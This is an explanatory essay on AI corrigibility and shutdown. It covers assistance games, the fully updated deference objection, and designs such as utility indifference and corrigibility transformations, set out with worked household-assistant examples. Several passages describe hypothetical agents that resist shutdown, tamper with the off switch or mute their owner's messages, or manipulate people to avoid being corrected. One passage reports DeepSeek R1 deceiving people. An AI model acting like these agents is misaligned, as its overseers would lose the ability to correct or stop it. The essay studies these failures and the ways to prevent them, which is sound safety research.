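This looks like a wrong goal, since the robot's formula gets her payoffs wrong. But Carey remarks that a faulty prior would cause the same problem, and we can easily rewrite his example that way by treating the sign as a second unknown and giving the robot a correct formula that covers both signs. The faulty robot then has a prior that gives the minus sign a probability of zero. It makes the same choices as before, but the error is now in its prior instead of its reward function.

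This result depends on the robot having given the minus sign zero probability. Suppose it had instead given the minus sign a 10% chance, and thought that she picked an action at random one time in a hundred. A single recommendation of the safe action would then have raised the robot's probability for the harmful case from 5% to about 91%, and it would have followed her advice.

Errors less extreme than a zero can also be in either an agent's beliefs or its goals and lead to the same choices. In the +10/−50 example, the overconfident agent gave the bad outcome a 1% chance when its evidence supported 10%. A second agent might correctly give it 10% but care too little about the harm, and value the good outcome at 11 and the bad one at −5. Both agents value acting at 9.4 and asking a reliable human at 9.9. New evidence multiplies the good and bad terms by the same factors for both agents, so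 if asking is free, they will make the same choice whatever evidence they get about the action. Someone who saw only their choices couldn't tell which agent had the false belief and which had the wrong goal.

### Whether a more capable agent would correct the error

Some defenders of assistance games think the fully updated deference objection conflates two problems. Arbital's agent considers three possible targets and gives no probability to what humans really want, and nobody expects assistance games to work with such a prior. If the true preferences are among the candidates, the agent's refusal to shut down is either justified or a mistake, and more capable agents should make fewer mistakes.

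On this view, the remaining difficulty is keeping systems calibrated when developers are competing. Developers may select systems for getting things done and care less about whether those systems have accurate beliefs. That would be a serious problem, but one of false beliefs rather than bad motives.

Critics reply that what counts as a mistake depends partly on the agent's own target. The paperclip AI made no mistake by its own standards when it learned that people prefer red. A more intelligent AI would have learned this sooner. An agent can perfectly apply a faulty rule for inferring its target, and greater capability will then only bring it to the wrong target faster.

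These critics conclude that an uncertain agent still needs a correct way of learning values. Many researchers doubt that anyone will find a rule that gives the right answer even with unlimited data, because people's behaviour may be consistent with many different sets of preferences. They want agents to accept correction as a safeguard against getting the rule wrong, but deference based on uncertainty is likely to fail in just the cases where the rule has failed.

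Russell thinks this understates the progress. He argues that if someone has to find the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing down an algorithm and proving that it works is a real advance, even though the algorithm isn't the answer. Yudkowsky grants that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But if the rule leads the agent to the wrong values, the agent won't let people shut it down just because the rule was about humans.

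A rule may also be good enough for some time even if it would be wrong once an agent had learned all it could. As long as agents are far from that point and research on how people make decisions keeps pace with AI, developers could keep replacing the rule with a better one. This is a reasonable hope for a household robot, but if an agent will be able to prevent its own replacement, the rule has to be good enough before the agent gains that ability.

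The critics are right about the paperclip AI, but their reply doesn't apply to every wrong prior. An assistant that is sure a full folder is empty is mistaken by its own standards as well as ours. We need a way to tell whether a wrong prior is a belief, as in this case, or a motive.

### Can the agent's own learning remove the error?

One test is whether further evidence could ever change the agent's mind. If it could, the error is a mistaken belief. If it couldn't, someone will have to rewrite the agent, as they would if it had the wrong goal.

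Treating a wrong prior as a belief if evidence can change it, and as a motive if evidence can't, helps a developer choose a remedy, but it draws the line in a strange place. Suppose one assistant thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the woman wants her old drafts, another thinks there is no chance, and an objection is ten times as likely if she wants them as if she doesn't. With the payoffs in the folder example, both would still think after ten objections that it was better for her to delete the drafts. After twelve, the first would think it as likely as not that she wants them, while the second would still think there was no chance. It would be odd to say that they had different motives all along because one started from a trillionth and the other from zero.

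The test also goes wrong when the agent is mistaken about an ordinary fact. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish two actions, one good and one bad, and performs the bad one whenever it decides to take either. When its owner chooses the good action, the robot sees her doing what it would have done. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should keep obeying if it can't make sense of its owner's early orders, but this robot predicts her orders perfectly, so it would pass their check and start acting on its own judgement. If the good action is shutting down, it may never shut down. The robot's own learning can't remove the error, but the error is about which action is which and isn't evidence of what the robot wants.

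### Would it serve her if it knew all the facts?

A better test is whether the agent wants whatever the person it works for wants, or wants some particular thing that it treats as what that person wants. Suppose a man has written down his utility function and locked it in a safe deposit box. He later shows his AI the paper, and it doesn't mention paperclips. An AI that wanted whatever was on the paper would give up on paperclips, but one that wanted paperclips would read the paper only to find out what colour to make them.

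An agent can fail this test even if it knows exactly what people want. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, another online discussion, treats learning people's utility function as the easy step, because even a permanently misaligned agent would want to learn it for its own purposes.

A formula from Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, makes the test more precise. His agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

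Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_u u(w) · P(C(u) | w).

Here w is a fully specified possible world, e is the agent's evidence, and a is an action. P(w | e, a) is the probability that w is the real world, given e and a. Each u is a candidate utility function, and P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is the correct one if w is the real world.

In the folder case, w includes everything about the woman, such as her habits, her memories and how she would react if she found the drafts gone. Evidence can change P(w | e, a), the assistant's view of which world it is in, but it can't change P(C(u) | w), because w already includes every fact that evidence could reveal. Although written as a probability, P(C(u) | w) works as a rule for turning facts about the woman into a goal. Armstrong uses "moral fact" to mean only a fact that the agent's programming treats as relevant to its morality, so the agent has no further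 standard by which it could find the rule mistaken.

A wrong prior is a faulty belief if the agent is wrong about which world it is in, even if it can never correct the error. If the agent would still pursue the wrong thing in a world it understood completely, the fault is in its motive.

| Agent | Could its own learning remove the error? | Would it serve her if it knew all the facts? |
|---|---|---|
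| Sees one chance in a trillion that she wants the drafts | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks it impossible that she would miss them | No | Yes |
| Can't tell shutting down from another action | No | Yes |
| Has Carey's sign error | No | No |
| Is unsure only about the colour of the paperclips | No | No |

Two assistants that are both certain deletion is good for her can therefore fail in different ways. One is sure that she won't miss the drafts, but would keep them if it could be convinced otherwise. The other correctly predicts that she will be in tears, but doesn't count this as a reason to keep them. The first has a false belief and the second a wrong motive, although a designer might describe both as giving zero probability to her actual preferences.

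Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, draw a similar line between an agent's probabilities about its environment and its utility function. They define misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility function and the human's, once both are on the same scale. When an agent learns its reward function by interacting with people, the component that predicts the reward is part of the utility function, so a faulty predictor makes the agent misaligned, even though prediction sounds like a matter of belief.

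The assistant that misread the woman's habit of opening her newest file is harder to classify. If it wants the order she would choose on reflection, its 50% figure is a false belief about how people behave, and it might correct the figure by asking her. But if it wants whatever order its model infers from the files she opens, the figure is part of what defines its goal. Date order is then correct by definition, and the assistant has no reason to care that she disagrees.

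Every agent that learns a person's preferences needs a rule for which of that person's wishes to serve, because people don't have tidy utility functions for it to discover. Alexander spent a day writing and rewriting his article, frowning and occasionally cursing the keyboard, and he asks whether this means that he prefers to spend his time that way. He also wants different things at different times, and sometimes wants a thing without its consequences. An agent could know all of this and still need the rule. More evidence about him wouldn't supply it unless the agent already had a rule for using that evidence. So even in an assistance game, the designers have to set part of the prior by choosing what the agent should pursue.

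### Desire as belief

Philosophers have a related debate about whether believing that something is good could amount to desiring it. David Hume held that no belief rationally requires a desire. In his 1988 paper "Desire as Belief", David Lewis used decision theory to state an opposing view, on which a rational agent desires something exactly as much as it believes that thing would be good. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explains that Lewis showed such an agent could not in general keep updating its beliefs in the Bayesian way.

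In a later, simpler version of his argument, the view implies that supposing that something is true must never change the probability that it is good. Learning easily breaks this rule. Suppose an agent is unsure whether the drafts will be deleted and whether that would be good, and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. The probability that deletion is good is then 1/2, whether or not we suppose that it happens. The agent then learns that at least one of the two is true, leaving three combinations with a probability of 1/3 each. The probability that deletion is good rises to 2/3, but it is still 1/2 supposing the deletion happens, so the agent's desire can't equal both.

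In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) recommends to both sides the view that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. An agent in an assistance game comes closer to fitting this view, since the assistant values deleting the drafts at the average of what it might be worth to the woman. Broome holds that this view is consistent with decision theory, although *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* shows that it conflicts with three other reasonable conditions except in trivial cases. If Broome is right, the assistant's preference for deleting can follow its beliefs about her very closely, but only because it measures goodness by her preferences, which Hume's followers would call a standing desire.

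Hájek and Pettit avoid Lewis's result by letting what counts as good depend on the agent's own state of mind. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy, since it gives no reason to call what counts as good objectively good. This dependence would be alarming in an assistant, because if what it counted as good shifted to match its desires, it could never discover that it wanted the wrong thing.

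### Avoiding an answer it can predict

Armstrong is concerned that an agent's present values can affect what it later learns. He imagines an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It considers cake and death equally likely to be the right thing to value, and it can ask its programmer which is right before acting. If it asks, it will fully adopt the answer.

If the agent asks, it will either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it will fully value whichever it does. Asking should therefore be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and give them half weight, which is worth 1.5, so it should ask. But a designer could easily have the agent judge its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. Asking then seems to be worth only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, which is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

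Correcting that mistake is not enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but still gives cake and death equal weight until it hears the answer. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, it can cause three deaths, worth 1.5. It chooses not to ask because it knows what the answer would be. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would even give something up for the chance to ask.

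With ordinary beliefs, a person who knows that a reliable forecast will predict rain already expects rain, and can't stay undecided by refusing to read it. Armstrong proposes that values should obey the same rule, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function afterwards must equal the probability it gives now. He shows that this must hold given any fact the agent might learn. Otherwise, an agent about to find out which option is easier could still avoid being told that the harder one is right.

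An assistant on the woman's laptop would have this fault if it counted her drafts as worth keeping only once she had said so. It might delete them without asking because it was sure she would say "keep them". If it had to ask, it could wait until she was tired or ask a leading question, two of the methods of manipulation Armstrong lists.

This assistant has no false beliefs about the woman. Its designers may have described it as uncertain about her preferences, and they might give it more chances to ask in order to help it. But its goal is to satisfy the preferences she has told it about, and it meets that goal better if she never tells it about the drafts.

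## Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

In the archive example, the assistant refuses to shut down because it expects to sort the woman's files better than she would. If it also wanted to stop when told, it would have a reason to comply however confident it was. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) describes such an agent, which serves a person's short-term preferences, including her preference that it turn off when she presses the button. An agent is *corrigible* if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating people. Christiano's agent is corrigible because the person wants it to be, so it has a reason to shut down even if it learns nothing new about her other goals from the order.

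The agent still has to believe that she wants it to turn off. Christiano thinks that even an agent with a poor model of her could predict this, and that more capable agents will predict it more easily. He is less confident in an agent that shares her long-term goals and defers only as a means to them, because a slight error about those goals could make it her adversary. He expects this to be a danger in assistance games, where the agent's model of her will inevitably be misspecified.

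Suppose the assistant counts disobeying a shutdown order as a loss of d to her. Staying on to learn how she wants the archive sorted is then worth 0.95 − d, and shutting down is still worth 0.6, so it complies if d is greater than 0.35. If it already knew how she wanted the archive sorted and could do a perfect job, worth 1, it would comply if d were greater than 0.4. The assistant can therefore still defer after it has learned everything, but only if d is greater than what it could gain by disobeying.

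### Why rewarding obedience can backfire

Even a large penalty for disobedience may not have the intended effect. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. Its path includes a tile that may trigger a shutdown order, and a button elsewhere on the grid prevents such orders. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and ignores any order. If its developers penalise it for ignoring orders, it first detours to press the button. If they reward it for obeying, it loops back over the tile to trigger an order.

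The developers could also penalise pressing the button. But outside a grid, an agent may prevent orders in ways that nobody has thought of. An assistant that expects a loss of d for disobeying the woman might mute her messages.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this problem, which Thorstad sets out. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The most important assumption here is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button.

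### Compensating the agent for shutdown

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out what a corrigible agent should do and considered making the agent indifferent to shutdown. This approach, called utility indifference, changes the agent's utility function to add exactly as much utility after a shutdown as the agent would otherwise have lost. If the assistant expects a utility of 0.95 from staying on and 0.6 from shutting down, the added utility is 0.35. The assistant then has no reason to prevent or provoke a shutdown order.

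Compensating the assistant for interruptions also removes reasons that it should have. Suppose it can sort the archive by a fast method, worth 0.95 if it finishes and 0.1 if she interrupts it, because her files would be left scattered. A careful method is worth 0.93 if it finishes and 0.6 if she interrupts. If there is a 50% chance of an interruption, the careful method is worth 0.765 to her on average and the fast one only 0.525. But the assistant receives more compensation when an interruption does more damage, so it values the fast method at 0.95 and the careful one at 0.93 whatever the chance of an interruption, and it chooses the fast one.

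An agent that is indifferent to shutdown would not give up even 0.01 units of utility to repair a broken off switch, since it is equally well off whether or not the switch works. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) objects that indifference removes some incentives to resist shutdown but doesn't make an agent honest or ensure that any agents it creates will be corrigible.

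### Gaps in the agent's preferences

A small error in the payment is also enough to end an agent's indifference. A payment that is 0.01 too small gives the assistant a slight reason to prevent shutdown, and one that is 0.01 too large gives it a slight reason to seek shutdown.

Thornley himself proposes leaving a gap in the agent's preferences. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music may still be unable to choose if the law firm offers her another pound a year. If she were indifferent, the extra pound would settle it, so she must instead lack a preference between the two careers. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. An assistant with such preferences would rather sort many files in a day than few, but it would have no preference between a day's work and a week's, so it would not give anything up to get the longer one.

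Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave like this in small grids where they collected coins. They rewarded the agents for *neutrality*, which they measured by

−Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l),

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the agent's choices lead to a game of length l. The measure is highest when every possible length is equally likely. They also rewarded *usefulness*, which compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The agents learned to do nearly as well as possible on both measures.

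Thorstad objects that this lowers performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button to extend the game and collect 100. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average instead of 100. It still gets the maximum score for usefulness because it collects every coin available in the time it has. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Even if a week's work on her archive would help the woman much more than a day's, an assistant like this would have no reason to prefer the week.

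Hudson adds that the design doesn't guarantee corrigibility either. The agent considers each length separately, so it treats even a tiny chance of continuing to run after a shutdown order as if it were certain.

### Putting obedience first

The assistant that lost d by disobeying would comply if d was large enough. But if it had 100 archives to sort and could gain 0.4 on each by staying on, d would have to be more than 40. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues point out that the number of tasks could be arbitrarily large, so no finite bonus for obedience is always enough. An infinite bonus would not work either, because every obedient option would be worth infinity, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer a well-sorted archive to a badly sorted one.

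They propose that the agent rank its options first by whether they respect the human's decision about shutdown, and consider how well they serve her task only to break ties. A dictionary orders words in a similar way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. If she has told the agent to shut down, it does so no matter how many archives are still unsorted. If she hasn't, shutting itself down would go against her decision, so it keeps working.

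Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this priority into the agent, because the agent would have difficulty learning it from examples of her choices. If the examples didn't record whether she had ordered a shutdown, the agent would learn only whether she usually preferred it to be on or off, and would apply that preference whatever she said.

Uncertainty still matters at the second step of their design, where the assistant decides whether to ask about a task. If it were certain that the woman's old drafts were rubbish and thought she might mistakenly keep them, it would delete them without asking, but it would stop as soon as she told it to.

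They also argue that the agent must allow for gaps in the human's preferences, whereas Thornley discusses gaps in the agent's own preferences. A rational person can look erratic when she is forced to choose, but they prove that if she can leave options unranked, deferring to her is again never clearly worse than the alternatives.

Their game takes her decision as given. If an assistant's first priority covered only orders it had received, it could mute her messages, obey every order that reached it, and go on sorting. Nayebi's design has a separate term to prevent this. It gives the agent five utilities, with larger weights on those higher in the list:

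1. waiting for the human's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. making only true statements
4. avoiding side effects that close off future options
5. doing the task

Muting her messages would help with the fifth at the expense of the second, so the agent wouldn't do it.

The weights, α₁ to α₅, are finite. Waiting scores +1 on the first utility, and acting at once or switching itself off scores −1, so waiting gains the agent 2α₁. At worst, waiting could lose it 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on side effects and 2Bα₅ on the task, where B is the largest size a task payoff can have. It therefore always waits if

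α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅.

This works because Nayebi assumes a limit on the task payoff. In games with many steps, later rewards also count for less.

Nayebi's first theorem shows that in one round of a partially observable off-switch game, the agent always waits, whatever each player knows and however often the human makes mistakes. In the example from Garber and colleagues, the assistant would therefore ask even about the legacy code. Asking would lower the average payoff if the assistant could say nothing else, but Nayebi's agent can send messages. It could tell the woman which code it had, so deferring to her would lower the payoff much less.

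This deference can still do harm if the human makes mistakes. An agent that is certain its only available action is worth −50 would still propose it, because switching itself off scores −1 on the first utility. If the human approved such proposals by mistake 5% of the time, she would lose 2.5 on average. The agent could warn her, but it couldn't withhold the proposal. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible and still leave people worse off on average. The proof that the five-utility design avoids this assumes that the human always stops the agent when she should expect stopping to be better, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

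### Acting as though it could refuse

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns almost any goal into one that leads an agent to accept updates, including shutdown. The agent first gets the ability to refuse an update without penalty, so working to prevent updates would waste effort. The transformation then scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused any update that came, whether or not it actually refuses. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting updates.

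With invented numbers and a bonus of 0.1, the agent on the grid would score its options as follows:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse orders | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target and accept orders | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, then refuse orders | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, then accept orders | 9 | 9.1 |

Going straight to the target and accepting orders used to be the worst option, because the agent might not reach it, but it is now the best. The agent cares only about the score of its current action, so it has no reason to keep the same goal for later. Hudson proves that, until an order arrives, the agent serves its original goal as well as an untransformed agent would.

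Unlike the off-switch game, the transformation doesn't require the agent to be trying to serve people. Even an AI that wanted to make paperclips could accept a new goal, as long as it didn't value keeping its old one for its own sake. So an obedient agent may still pursue the wrong task whenever nobody is correcting it.

The method discourages the agent from preventing orders only if the agent would lose something by doing so. If the button were already on its path, it would lose nothing by pressing it. The agent also judges its actions as if no order would ever interrupt it. Like the indifferent assistant, it would therefore choose the fast way to sort the archive, even if an interruption would leave the files scattered. Hudson suggests addressing such problems through the original goal, for example by making the assistant value keeping the files tidy throughout.

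### Corrigibility as the only goal

All these designs leave the agent with a task it would pursue if nobody intervened. Some researchers would rather make corrigibility its only goal. The assistant would then sort the archive because the woman had asked it to, but its ultimate aim would be to keep her able to understand, correct and stop it. It would volunteer information about its plans instead of just waiting for orders.

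They argue that an agent can be dangerous even if it doesn't resist shutdown. An agent that wants paperclips might manipulate people to get more paperclips, even if it were indifferent to its off switch. An agent that wanted only to be corrigible would have no reason to manipulate people.

Critics worry that a goal about a relationship with a person is complicated and may be harder to train reliably than a simple disposition to shut down. An agent with such a goal would also have no values of its own that would give it reason to refuse a harmful order, so its behaviour would depend heavily on who gave it orders.

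### What a refusal shows

In an assistance game, an agent that knowingly disobeys an order may be wrong about what is best for the human, or it may be right. If obeying her is supposed to be its first priority, neither possibility is enough to explain why it disobeyed. The assistant should have stopped even if it was right that it would sort the archive better than she would. If it knows she has told it to stop, and it is able to stop but carries on, its motives are at fault. Either it never acquired the intended priority or it wants something else more.

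The assistant can still fail to stop because of a false belief. Suppose the woman says "stop" during a video call, and the assistant thinks she is talking to someone on the call. Let p be the probability the assistant gives to her having meant it. In the two-step design of Benavoli and colleagues, the first step scores 1 for doing what she decided about shutdown and 0 for doing the opposite. Stopping therefore scores p on average and carrying on scores 1 − p, so the assistant stops if p is above 50%.

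If the assistant's evidence supported 90% confidence that she meant it, but it was only 40% confident, that error explains why it carried on. She could correct it by saying "I meant you." The value of the archive makes no difference at this step, so overconfidence about how she wants her files sorted wouldn't stop the assistant from obeying.

If the assistant had muted her microphone before the call so that no order could reach it, it could truthfully say that it never heard one. But it would still be badly motivated, even if all its beliefs were correct, because it acted to avoid hearing one. Its designers might have caused this by giving priority only to the orders it hears.

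Christiano reaches a different conclusion about an agent that serves people's short-term preferences. He argues that if people are on average unhappy with how corrigible it is, then "by construction it is mistaken" about those preferences. But this assumes the agent's motive, as premise (1) of the argument from silence to error did. An agent that knew a person wanted it to stop and carried on anyway would not be the kind he describes.

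### Obeying mistaken orders

An agent that always obeys will sometimes obey when it shouldn't. If the self-driving car always stopped when someone pressed its off switch, it would stop for the toddler on half of its trips. Defenders of justified refusal would count each of those lost trips against the design. The car's designers could let only a parent stop it, but then the car would need to know who had pressed the switch.

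Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is still a better candidate for absolute priority than most rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a car that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse a trip to get coffee. An order to shut down is much clearer, and people can prepare for its consequences. An aeroplane's autopilot can safely switch off if a qualified pilot is there to take over. In their view, the agent's surroundings need to make stopping safe, so that the agent doesn't have to judge each time whether it is.

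The benefits of absolute obedience can outweigh its drawbacks even if most refusals would be justified. For example, hard-coding Carey's robot to obey shutdown orders protected the human from a possible sign error, without anyone having to identify the faulty robots.

### The motive to defer can be wrong too

Developers could also specify or train the motive to defer incorrectly. The agent might learn to obey whoever is typing when it should obey its owner, or to obey only orders that contain the word "shutdown".

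Christiano expects approximate success to be enough. An agent that knows a person's preferences only roughly still knows that she would like it to understand them better, so it should help her correct it and build successors that share her preferences more closely. He compares such agents to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path. An agent that must share her values exactly is more like someone on a balance beam.

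Yudkowsky doubts that this is safe if the agent learned corrigibility from examples and nobody can state it precisely. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then interpret the same principle in an extreme way once it is more intelligent. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, so it wouldn't be a principle for the agent to reconsider. But he accepts that learned corrigibility can itself fail in unfamiliar situations, so it isn't enough on its own to prevent failures there.

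Nayebi puts a limit on how much harm small errors can do. Let ε_model be the largest error in the agent's learned utility, and ε_ctrl how far its plan falls short of the best one by the true utility. The probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or causes an unwanted side effect is then at most

C · (ε_ctrl + 4·ε_model),

where C is smaller if the gaps between the weights are larger. If C is 0.03 and both errors are 0.2, for example, the limit is 3%. But ε_model is the largest error over every possible history of the game, including those that never came up in training. If the agent had never heard anyone say "stop" during a video call, its error there could be large, and the limit would tell its developers very little. Nayebi accepts that the remaining problem is the ordinary one in machine learning of collecting enough data and generalising from it.

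### Whether agents need a special design

Thorstad argues that special designs may be unnecessary, at least for stopping an AI that is about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. But an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will distinguish preventing a shutdown nobody has asked for from preventing one people have urgently requested.

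Thorstad thinks an argument from the theorem to a catastrophe must also show that agents will care so little about people that they ignore emphatic warnings. It is much easier to show that agents won't always do what people want. Thorstad's dog doesn't always do what he wants either, "but he will not eat me."

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár gave a reason to expect trained agents to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. They assume that training determines an agent's reward function only for situations it has already met, and that all reward functions consistent with its training are equally likely. Suppose the agent is in a new situation where it could either shut down or reach a state that it can keep returning to. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and for that state gives an equally likely function under which a sufficiently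 patient agent prefers to avoid shutdown. If there are many such states, most of the possible functions favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. In the same way, it could learn from familiar cases that it should honour shutdown requests in new ones.

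This is a good objection to the proof, but it doesn't show that agents will learn to honour the requests. Thorstad argues partly that a request to stop can change what an agent expects to happen, but the fully updated deference objection shows how a request can stop having that effect. The rest of the case relies on the agent caring about people's wishes, including their wish that it stop. This is close to the motive that Christiano wants agents to have. If ordinary training already gives agents this motive, developers can avoid the loss of performance from neutrality between short and long games.

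## Telling a belief failure from a motive failure in practice

In the +10/−50 example, suppose the action is deleting a folder and the bad outcome is that the woman still wants it. The overconfident assistant shares her values but puts the chance that she still wants the folder at 1% when the evidence supports 10%. A careless assistant correctly puts the chance at 10% but counts the loss of a wanted folder as only 5 instead of 50.

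| Assistant | Chance that she wants the folder | Value of deleting it if she does | Acting at once | Asking | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 1% | −50 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Careless | 10% | −5 | 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 |

If asking a question lowers the payoff by 1, an assistant with the right probability and the right values would still ask before deleting the folder. Both of these assistants delete it without asking, the first because it has a false belief and the second because it has the wrong motive.

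An observer might try to learn more by lowering the penalty for asking questions. Both assistants start asking when the penalty falls below 0.5. From this the observer can infer that the probability of a loss multiplied by its size is 0.5, but not either number separately. A 0.1% chance of losing 500, for example, would give the same result.

### What choices can reveal

The traditional way to measure someone's beliefs is to offer bets. Suppose the observer offers to sell the assistant a ticket that pays one credit if the woman wants the folder. If the assistant will pay at most 0.10 credits for it, it seems to think there is a 10% chance that she wants the folder.

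But suppose the credits pay for data recovery, so they are worth more to the assistant when she has lost something she wanted. If they are worth eleven times as much in that case, an assistant that thinks the probability of such a loss is only 1% will also pay up to 0.10.

Economists call this problem state-dependent utility, because the value of the prize depends on the state of the world. To infer a single probability from someone's choices, an observer has to assume that some prize is equally valuable in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, point out that there are often several candidates for this prize, and each can lead to a different "unique" probability. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices.

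The problem is worse if the observer can't assume the agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how a machine could work out what a person wants from what she does. Their mathematics also applies to a person watching a machine. They describe behaviour as a policy π, which gives an action for every situation, and split it into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what the agent wants into what it does, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's biases, and any false beliefs would belong there too.

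Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner could produce the same policy whatever the reward function was. Suppose an assistant always deletes old folders without asking. It may want them gone and act accordingly, want to keep them but always pick the worst action by its own standards, or want nothing and delete folders by rote.

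Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Each of these three explanations needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, and no explanation of the behaviour can be much shorter than the policy. A more sensible explanation, such as that the assistant wants to please its owner but misjudges certain kinds of folder, will probably be longer because it has to specify the misjudgements. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds very little length, so for every account in which the assistant tries to help and mostly succeeds, there is another about as simple in which it tries to do harm and mostly fails.

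An agent's policy covers every situation, including any that an experimenter could set up. Experiments on behaviour therefore can't settle whether the agent is mistaken or badly motivated unless the experimenter also assumes something about how beliefs and goals lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions". They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about one another's motives. One such assumption a developer might make is that telling an assistant a fact changes its beliefs but not its goals.

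### Giving the assistant the missing facts

Under that assumption, a developer can try one of the tests for a wrong prior: whether the agent would serve her if it knew all the facts. She can supply the facts and see what the agent does.

A third assistant wants what the woman wants and gives the right probability, but believes that losing a wanted folder would harm her by only 5. It behaves exactly like the careless assistant, although its error is a false belief about her. The next table shows how Δ changes when each assistant learns something new and believes it.

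| New information | Overconfident | Underestimates her loss | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She still wants one such folder in ten | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Losing a wanted folder costs her 50 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

When asking a question carries a penalty of 1, the first two assistants start asking once they learn the fact they lacked, but the careless one never does.

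The developer has to choose the facts carefully. If she told all three assistants that the woman definitely wanted this folder, all three would keep it, since even the careless one would rather not lose 5. Only an assistant that gained from deleting the folder even when the woman wanted it would still delete it.

She could also clarify the instruction, for instance by adding "ask before you delete anything". All three assistants might then ask, which would protect the folder but show little about why they hadn't asked before. An assistant that serves the woman would treat the instruction as evidence of what she wants. A careless one might adopt a new goal of following it, or expect a penalty for ignoring it. An instruction can therefore change an agent's motives as well as its beliefs, and a change in behaviour doesn't show which changed.

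A more direct method is to ask the assistants how likely the woman is to want the folder. If they answer honestly, one says 1% and the other two say 10%. The developer should ask before the assistant has decided what to do, so that it has no decision to defend. She should also ask about many folders, so that she can compare its answers with what the woman actually wanted. But an assistant that wants to delete folders has a reason to say 1% whatever it believes. A language model might also produce the number by a process unrelated to how it decides whether to delete.

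Researchers who diagnose misbehaviour in real models face the same difficulties. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that careful changes to the prompt or the environment were by far the best way to verify a hypothesis about a model's motives, but warns that it can be hard to tell what such a change has altered. It recommends combining several unrelated methods. Varying the stakes could be one of them. In one case, its investigators concluded that DeepSeek R1 had deceived people to stay consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which was part of the set-up. The guide *how to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives can produce interesting behaviour that is only an artefact of the conflict.

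### Systems that learn how to act

The assistants in these examples are defined as having probabilities and values, but a trained neural network may not have such clearly defined ones. Training searches for a program that scores well on the training examples, and many different programs would behave the same way on them. Some might keep track of what the user could want and narrow it down, as an agent in an assistance game does. Others might only have learned when asking a question tends to earn a good rating. Developers don't choose which program training finds, so they can't assume that a model that asks questions is uncertain about its user's goals, or that one that never asks is sure of them.

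*AssistanceZero* describes an assistant that does represent this uncertainty. The assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the player can see the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The two share a score, which rises by a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block and falls by a point for each mistake.

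The researchers first used a standard training method in which the assistant learned directly from the score. It had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant ended up doing almost nothing. Even after several adjustments, it built only 7% of the house. Someone watching might have thought it was waiting to find out what the player wanted.

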